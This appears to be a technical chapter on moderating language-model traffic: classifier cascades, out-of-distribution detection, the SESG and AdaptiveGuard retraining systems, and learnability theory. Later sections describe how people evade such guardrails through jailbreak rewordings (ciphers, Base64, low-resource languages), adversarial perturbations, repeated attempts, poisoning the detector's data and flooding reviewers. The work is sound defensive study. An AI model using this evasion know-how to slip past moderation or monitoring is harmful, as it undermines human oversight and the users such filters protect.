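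Sending flagged requests to a stronger model is probably the best default for a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade at Anthropic, built to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a model that costs roughly three times as much to run. The cascade costs about 43% as much as running the larger model on everything (a third for the small classifier plus a tenth for the larger one). Since a flag from the small classifier leads only to a second check, the operator can tolerate many false positives. A later version, which uses a linear probe for the first check, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system.

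In the base-rate example, suppose the stronger model recognises 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 40 true flags and 100 false ones remain, which a single reviewer could read in a morning. These rates are optimistic, because the harmless requests that reach the second model are the ones the first model flagged as suspicious. The second model also has to recognise more kinds of misuse than the first. If its developer trained it on the same three categories, it would probably clear the casino request. A general model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless, without a list of categories, is more likely to flag it.

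The first stage can also discard new attacks before the stronger model receives them. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this for attacks on websites, with each system set to escalate about 5% of harmless traffic. For one kind of attack held out of training, a fast language model alone escalated 99% of cases. When a first-stage filter passed it only the most suspicious 20% of traffic, that fell to 79% with one filter and 19% with another. A rule-based filter that was not trained on attack data kept the figure at 97%. But with the same rules, the two stages together escalated only 29% of attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules gave most of them a score of zero, the same as ordinary traffic.

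Human review is usually the largest cost. According to *Escalate or Close*, a slow stage that examines 1% of harmless traffic costs more than the fast stage once one examination costs more than 100 fast checks, or about $0.003 with the paper's fast model. A minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour costs $0.50. At one minute per flag, reviewing all 10,044 flags in the base-rate example would cost about $5,000 a day, or $112 for each harmful request found.

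An operator can use several thresholds to apply different actions to different requests. Bista and colleagues clear emails with a p-value above 0.10, send those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and block anything lower in a way that staff can reverse. Out of a million harmless requests, these thresholds would flag up to 100,000, including up to 5,000 that would be blocked. That is too many when misuse is rare, but the tiers could work with lower thresholds.

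*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, where the share of traffic that falls between them determines how much extra computation is needed. This design suits a general harm score, because a very high score is a reason to block a request. A very large distance from the training data, however, may only mean that a harmless user wrote in Swahili.

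### How Sangfor finds and closes gaps

Reviewers can work faster if they judge groups of similar requests instead of single ones. SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that Ming and colleagues built to update Sangfor's guardrail, does this for requests that lie far from the training data. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each conversation into a list of numbers.
2. SESG finds the 10 nearest training examples and averages their cosine distances from the conversation. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way.
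3. It keeps conversations whose average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the same score among the training examples, each compared with the others.
4. It groups the remaining conversations into clusters and passes on only those with at least 30 members.
5. Sangfor's security staff decide whether a cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.
6. For a confirmed harm, language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless.
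7. SESG checks the examples and runs the current guardrail eight times on each. It keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and a share of the easier ones.
8. It retrains the guardrail from its base model on all the data collected so far.

The new version replaces the old one if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If F1 on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new data. In all other cases it adds a round of reinforcement learning.

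The minimum cluster size of 30 greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read. If 10,000 requests a day exceeded the distance threshold, they could form at most 333 clusters, and reviewers could read a few requests from each. However, rare misuse takes longer to appear. If three casino requests a day exceeded the threshold, they would need ten days to form a cluster, and a very dangerous request that occurred only once would never reach a reviewer this way.

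The threshold in step 3 also comes from training data, not live traffic. Staff wrote most of that data to meet customers' requirements, so it may differ a lot from what users send. If it does, far more than 1% of harmless conversations could exceed the threshold. Recomputing the threshold after each update does not solve this, although it stops a harm from looking new once the guardrail has learned it. Setting the threshold from quantiles of recent harmless traffic would control the number of false flags better.

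Retraining itself worked well. A round took about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and only about 2 of those hours were human work. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the security staff after two failed attempts. Over the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail, F1 on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, so learning the new threats did not noticeably harm the guardrail elsewhere.

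The easier examples in step 7 reduced false positives. When Ming and colleagues trained the guardrail only on the difficult gambling examples, it flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling requests and caught 89.9% of harmful ones. With SESG's usual mixture, it flagged 1.5% of the harmless requests and caught 98.9% of the harmful ones.

The 14 closed scenarios are evidence about retraining, not about the distance detector. Ming and colleagues write that new categories of harm come to light mainly through customers, as when the bank reported gambling requests. They added the distance detector to find categories that nobody had named yet, but they do not report how many it found. SESG relies on staff to collect examples of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before anyone notices the threat. An easy way for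 customers to report missed requests may therefore help an operator more than a better distance score.

Human confirmation slows each round slightly, but it keeps harmless clusters from becoming training data for a new harm category. It also makes the system harder to poison with misleading requests.

### Updating automatically with AdaptiveGuard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried a more automatic approach in *AdaptiveGuard*, where flagging a prompt as unfamiliar starts an update. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. The guardrail is a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, trained to classify about 19,000 short prompts as safe or unsafe.

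They also used 17,176 known jailbreaks as outliers during training. The extra loss uses the energy score, which is higher for less familiar inputs:

outlier loss = average of max(0, energy − a)² over ordinary prompts + average of max(0, b − energy)² over jailbreaks

Training therefore pushes ordinary prompts below energy a and jailbreaks above energy b. If a is −4 and b is 0, an ordinary prompt with an energy of −3 adds 1 to its sum, and a jailbreak with an energy of −2 adds 4. Once running, however, the guardrail detects unfamiliar prompts by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the safe and unsafe averages. In the tests, this worked better than using energy.

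Yang and colleagues made 1,050 jailbreaks by rewriting unsafe prompts with ten techniques, such as role-play, ciphers and translation into Zulu. They mixed these with 954 ordinary prompts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of distances in the training data. The detector had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%.

These are strong results for requests that are new in form, but the precision depends on more than half of the test prompts being jailbreaks. The two figures imply about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the threshold should have allowed about 1%. This is probably because the model fits its training data more closely than new prompts, so a calibration sample should contain only prompts that the detector did not train on. If a million requests included 100 jailbreaks, a 3.5% false positive rate would mean that fewer than one flag in 300 was correct.

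In the adaptation tests, Yang and colleagues updated a small number of added parameters after each detected jailbreak, then measured how many held-out jailbreaks of the same type the guardrail caught. The guardrail needed a median of 2 updates to reach its best result, compared with 4 for Llama Guard. Base64 encoding and Zulu took longer than most techniques. The guardrail's F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the larger Llama Guard model after the same kind of updates. When one guardrail learned all ten techniques in sequence, it caught every held-out jailbreak in the tests run after each technique.

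All the prompts in these updates were real jailbreaks that the detector had already found. On live traffic, the detector would also flag thousands of harmless prompts. If the guardrail learned to treat them as unsafe, it would start blocking ordinary users who write in an unusual way, so someone has to label flagged prompts before training on them.

The method also depends on the detector flagging the threat. In the tests on Sangfor's threats, AdaptiveGuard never updated on the two kinds of misinformation that its detector missed. The detector flagged some of the gambling training examples, but Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard the full set. Its F1 on gambling reached 86.4%, compared with 98.6% for SESG.

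## When people search for requests the detector misses

Most of the tests so far measured accidental novelty: nobody had chosen the unfamiliar requests to get past the detector. A person who wants help with an unlicensed casino can reword a refused request, try again the next day or open another account. Rejection relies on six assumptions that are mostly reasonable when novelty is accidental:

- Unfamiliar requests come from a fixed distribution.
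- They lack features that the classifier learned from its training data.
- Small changes to a request barely change its score.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- Flagged requests are safe to learn from.
- Harmless flags arrive at a rate that reviewers can handle.

### A fixed distribution of unfamiliar requests

A detector's recall can fall without any change to the detector if people notice which requests get through and switch to those. Suppose an operator measures a recall of 45% on held-out harms, and the misuse consists of three equally common kinds, of which the detector catches 80%, 40% and 15%. If everyone switches to the third kind, recall falls to 15%. The operator can reasonably expect recall to stay near 45% next month if new misuse appears for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as a new law.

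A better detector can't fully stop people from finding requests it misses. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions matter. This is because any useful detector accepts some inputs, and the unfamiliar data could consist mainly of inputs like those.

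Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied which assumptions would be enough. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grows. It has to do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. One necessary condition is that, for any share α of unfamiliar inputs:

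lowest loss on the mixture = (1 − α) × lowest loss on familiar inputs + α × lowest loss on unfamiliar inputs

Leaving aside confusion between known classes, a detector that accepts everything has no loss on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything has no loss on unfamiliar inputs. The right-hand side is then 0, so the condition requires a single detector that makes no mistakes on either kind of input. No detector can do this if the two distributions overlap. In moderation they may well overlap, because a licensed betting company and an unlicensed one could send exactly the same request.

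Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to detectors of any complexity, even when the number of examples needed can differ between distributions. Learning can fail because a finite training set leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs could lie.

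Garov and Chaudhuri also found conditions under which detection is learnable. In one, unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones, so the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. If the training requests lie at 1, 2 and 4 on a line and τ is 0.6, it accepts everything from 0.4 to 2.6 and from 3.4 to 4.6. It never accepts an unfamiliar request. It would wrongly reject a familiar one at 3, but such mistakes become rare as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the distributions do not overlap and the density of one of them changes smoothly.

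Requests in classical Chinese may lie far enough from ordinary traffic to satisfy the distance condition. The casino request may not, and a person who chooses inputs can look for harmful requests even closer to harmless ones. In another positive result, Fang and colleagues showed that for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Messages of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 meet this condition, but there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them, so the result has little practical value for text.

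The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible harm, but a detector could still work on gambling or another particular harm. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, so choosing a different threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

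### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that image classifiers detect unseen classes mainly through the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An object from an unseen class activates fewer of the features that raise a known class's logit, so the maximum logit is lower. The network may have no feature for what makes the object new.

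The first experiment used a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An image from a known class had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for an image from an unseen class. In the second experiment, blurring the main object in photographs showed which features depended on it. The lowest maximum logit for any unseen-class photograph was about 7.5 below the average for known images, and 6.2 of this difference came from features that normally respond to a known object. Across all 857 photographs of unseen classes, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

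The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The hypothesis further predicts that training on more classes will help by giving the network more informative features. Adding 80 classes to a classifier with 10 known ones raised AUROC on unseen classes from 0.76 to 0.89. This is another reason to train a moderation classifier on more kinds of harm than the operator needs to report.

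The assumption can fail for harmful requests in ordinary language even when nobody is trying to evade the detector. The casino request may contain many features that raise a harmless score, because harmless training messages also mention websites, customers and advertising. The request is harmful because it combines betting with a missing licence, and the classifier may have no feature for that combination.

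Lang and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, use the term "familiarity trap" for a related problem in which classifiers often mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence. In moderation, this mistake does the most damage when the similar known category is harmless.

Familiar content can also hide unfamiliar content. Dietterich and Guyer point out that a photograph containing both a known and a new object will have a high maximum logit because of the known one. They suggest locating the objects and scoring each separately. An operator could similarly score parts of a long conversation separately, but this adds false positives. If a conversation has ten parts and the detector wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 1%, it flags 9.6% of harmless conversations. Reducing this to 1% requires a false positive rate of about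 0.1% per part, which lowers recall.

### Small changes to an input

Accidental changes, such as typing errors or different lighting in a photograph, usually have little effect on a detector's score. Deliberate changes can have a much larger effect because they can be aimed at the detector's weaknesses. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 1 typically moves the logit by about 0.6, because most of the changes cancel. If each change is instead chosen to raise the logit, the logit rises by about 31.

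Sehwag and colleagues (*Better the Devil you Know*, 2019) tested this on two detectors for unfamiliar images. ODIN is based on softmax confidence, and the other detector uses a classifier trained to give every known class equal probability when shown artificial outliers. They set both thresholds to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images. On unaltered images, ODIN caught more than 78% of each unfamiliar dataset, and the second detector caught 83.5% of the ImageNet photographs. They then altered the unfamiliar images to raise the classifier's confidence in a known class. The table shows the share of altered images that each detector missed. The limit is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

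| Unfamiliar images | ODIN, limit 8 | ODIN, limit 16 | Second detector, limit 8 | Second detector, limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The second detector did better, but perhaps only because its classifier gave the attack little information about which changes would help. A different attack might have been more effective. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), a follow-up, reports attack success rates close to 100% in most cases across six detectors.

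Developers can train a detector on altered images to make it more robust. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) did this with both familiar images and outliers, and reported a 58.4% improvement in AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10. Its method, ALOE, performed poorly in later tests. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) attacked ALOE and other defences with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255, and almost all the defences did worse than chance. A detector can do worse than chance because the attack makes unfamiliar images look familiar and vice versa, which can reverse their ranking.

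Earlier evaluations had often used changes as small as 1 out of 255, or had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also proposed a defence that did much better than the others, but the field's history is a reason to be cautious about any defence that only its developers have attacked.

Certified detection avoids this uncertainty by proving a limit on the score. In the earlier example with a violence logit of 2 × injury − 4, suppose an unfamiliar request has an injury value of 1. If an attacker can change that value by at most 0.2, the logit can't exceed −1.6. The violence score then can't exceed 0.17, so no such change can raise it above a threshold of 0.5. For a neural network, the developer has to calculate such limits through every layer, and they may become too loose to be useful.

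Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained classifiers to keep this upper limit low on outliers. They obtained guarantees of low confidence even for handwritten letters shown to a digit classifier that had never trained on letters. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a successor designed to provide guarantees without reducing accuracy on familiar images. Its guarantees cover alterations to unfamiliar images only, so an attacker might still be able to cause false alarms by altering familiar ones.

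These results don't transfer directly to text. An attacker can't change a word by 3%, and a chatbot's operator usually keeps the classifier's weights private, so it's harder to work out which changes will help. The miss rates in the table may therefore overstate how easily small edits fool a text moderator. But attackers don't have to limit themselves to small edits. They can express the same intention in entirely different words, which a certificate for a few word substitutions doesn't cover.

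### Why rejecting altered inputs is hard

Rejecting an altered input might seem much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector classifies an original message correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within distance ε of it. The following procedure then correctly classifies every version within ε/2, without rejecting any:

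1. Run the detector on the altered message. If it returns a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects the message, search everything within ε/2 of the altered message for something the detector accepts, and use the class it returns for that.

The search always succeeds, because the original message is within ε/2 of the search's starting point and the detector accepts it. Any other message the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's class for it is also correct.

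If distance is the number of substituted words, a detector that handles four substitutions can be converted into a classifier that handles two. The classifier would be extremely slow, since a 100-word message has about 500 billion versions with two substitutions if each position has 10,000 possible words. But the conversion needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. A very robust detector would therefore be nearly as surprising as a very robust classifier.

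Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors for altered images and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One claim implied an accuracy of 75% at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to defeat the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

For a text moderator, the theorem applies to known harms with small changes in wording. If the classifier handles such changes badly, a developer should not expect a reject option to solve the problem, though it has some value because the detector can handle changes twice as large. The theorem doesn't apply to the casino request, which is not a slightly altered version of a training message with a known class. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number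 of substituted words. A judgement that two messages mean roughly the same thing may not obey it, because many small changes in meaning can add up to a large one.

### Repeated attempts

A detector with 45% recall can stop much less than 45% of misuse, because a person can try more than once. If the detector flags each attempt with an independent probability of 0.45, the chance that it flags all five of someone's attempts is 0.45⁵, or about 2%, and the chance that it flags none is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

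| Attempts | At least one passes | At least one is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 99.7% |

If a person makes five attempts, the detector will almost certainly miss at least one and flag at least one. The flags are useful to an operator who links them to accounts. They help less when the person needs only one answer, because someone who stops after the first success has a 55% chance of never being flagged.

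A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, because a harmless user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag at a false positive rate of 1%. Two flags in five requests are stronger evidence. Suppose the million daily requests in the earlier base-rate example come from 200,000 accounts with five requests each, and 20 of those accounts send all 100 harmful requests. Selecting accounts with at least two flags would find about 15 of the 20, along with about 196 harmless accounts. About one in 14 selected accounts would be misusing the service, whereas one in 223 flagged requests was harmful in the earlier example.

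In practice, attempts are correlated. In the extreme case, the detector treats all five attempts alike, so at least one passes only 55% of the time and at least one is flagged only 45% of the time. More realistically, a detector might catch 80% of requests for half of the new harms and 10% for the other half, which still gives an average recall of 45%. If all five attempts concern the same harm, at least one passes 84% of the time and at least one is flagged 70% of the time. The people it never flags are mostly asking about the harms it detects badly, so linking accounts helps least with those harms.

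Flags on harmless accounts are correlated too. A person who always writes in Swahili, or who often asks for help to stop gambling, may collect flags quickly. Two flags are therefore enough reason to review an account but not enough to close it.

People also learn from earlier attempts. They can change a request that the system blocks and reuse one that it answers, so later attempts succeed more often than they would if attempts were independent. If a flag only triggers a second check, users learn less about the detector's threshold than they would from an immediate refusal. They can also spread attempts over several accounts, so an operator should look for similar requests across accounts.

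### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

A person who has found one request that passes can send it again and again. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that no classifier that judges inputs one at a time can prevent this, however robust it is. Their algorithm, Rejectron, examines a whole batch of unlabelled inputs:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled examples.
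2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on a sizeable share of the batch.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such classifier exists.

Suppose a batch of 10,000 requests contains 500 versions of the casino request, and the first classifier labels them all harmless. If nothing in the training data resembles them, another classifier could label them harmful and fit the training data equally well. Rejectron would then reject all 500. If the batch contained only one casino request, Rejectron would probably accept it, because a disagreement about one input is too small to trigger a rejection.

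The algorithm comes with a guarantee that covers any inputs an adversary might choose, even one who knows the classifier and the algorithm. With n training examples and n inputs in the batch, two error rates are very likely to stay below about:

√(2d × log₂(2n) ÷ n)

The two error rates are the share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and misclassifies, and the share of ordinary inputs that it would reject. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the classifier is. For a linear classifier, it is the number of features plus one. To keep both rates below 10%, a linear classifier with 20 features needs about 72,000 training examples and as many inputs in the batch. One that uses 4,096 activations of a language model as features needs about 21 million of each.

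The guarantee has three other conditions that matter for moderation:

- The correct labels must follow a rule that the chosen type of classifier can represent.
- That rule must stay the same after training. It changes if training data labelled gambling requests harmless and a customer then bans them.
- The operator must have a batch of inputs before deciding what to reject. A chatbot has to answer immediately, but the operator could still run the algorithm once a day and review what it rejects.

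The guarantee is also of little use against rare misuse. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a moderator could miss all of them with an error rate of 0.01%, far below the 10% limit. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many harmless requests on new topics the algorithm rejects, since it protects only requests that resemble the training data. The main idea that carries over to moderation is judging requests in groups. Goldwasser and colleagues note that inputs can look normal individually but suspicious together, which is also a good reason to cluster unfamiliar requests before review.

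### Learning from flagged requests

Learning from flagged requests works well when ordinary users send them and reviewers label them correctly. Feng and colleagues recommend adding harmless but unusual conversations to the training data, and in their test, 20 Swahili examples removed most of the false alarms. But if 20 messages can change a detector that much, someone could send messages in order to change it, an attack called data poisoning.

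The obvious danger is that the system learns from wrong labels. If it automatically learns to block whatever it flags, people could send unusual but harmless messages to make it block harmless requests. If it instead treats every unreported message as harmless, repeated casino requests could teach it to accept them. Human confirmation, which Ming and colleagues built into SESG, guards against both mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that their guarantee still holds if an adversary adds any number of correctly labeled training examples.

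A distance detector doesn't use labels, so correctly labelled training examples can still cause it to miss harmful requests. If its score is based on the fifth-closest training example, five correctly labelled harmless messages about running a casino would be enough to make later casino requests look familiar. Reviewers who approve a harmless message for training should also consider which harmful requests it resembles. Developers would reduce the risk by training a general harm score on matched harmful and harmless examples before adding the topic to the detector's data.

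Harmless requests can also shift a threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of 10,000 recent harmless requests, and someone adds 100 very strange ones. The new threshold flags 101 of the 10,100 requests, including the 100 strange ones. The false positive rate for everyone else drops from 1% to about 0.01%, and recall falls too. Removing harmful requests from the sample doesn't help, because the added ones are harmless. Limiting each account to one or two requests in the sample would help, unless the person has many accounts.

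### Flooding the reviewers

When nobody is sending unusual messages on purpose, the number of false flags is fairly predictable, and an operator can hire enough reviewers to handle them. But someone who can trigger flags deliberately can fill the review queue with harmless messages. Sehwag and colleagues got a commercial image-moderation service to label clearly harmless images as objectionable with high confidence, and warned that people could use many fake accounts to overwhelm human moderators with such images.

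In the earlier cascade example, 40 true flags and 100 false ones reached human reviewers each day. One reviewer who spends a minute on each flag can read 480 in eight hours, more than enough to cover all 140. If a flood adds 10,000 harmless flags and the reviewer picks 480 at random, they will find only about 2 of the 40 harmful requests.

Grouping the flags by account reduces the extra work. If the 10,000 extra flags come from 50 accounts and the reviewer reads at most three from each, the flood adds at most 150 flags to the day's work. If they come from 10,000 accounts, the limit has no effect, so the defence depends on how hard it is to open accounts in bulk. Grouping similar messages can help then, but the reviewer should read several from each group because someone may have hidden harmful requests among harmless ones.

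The order of the queue also affects how easily people can flood it. Almost anyone can write a strange message, so a queue sorted by distance from the training data is easy to flood. Sorting by a general harm score makes this harder, because the messages then have to look harmful as well as unusual. The operator should still spend part of each day reviewing a random sample of the remaining flags, since a new harm may have a low harm score.
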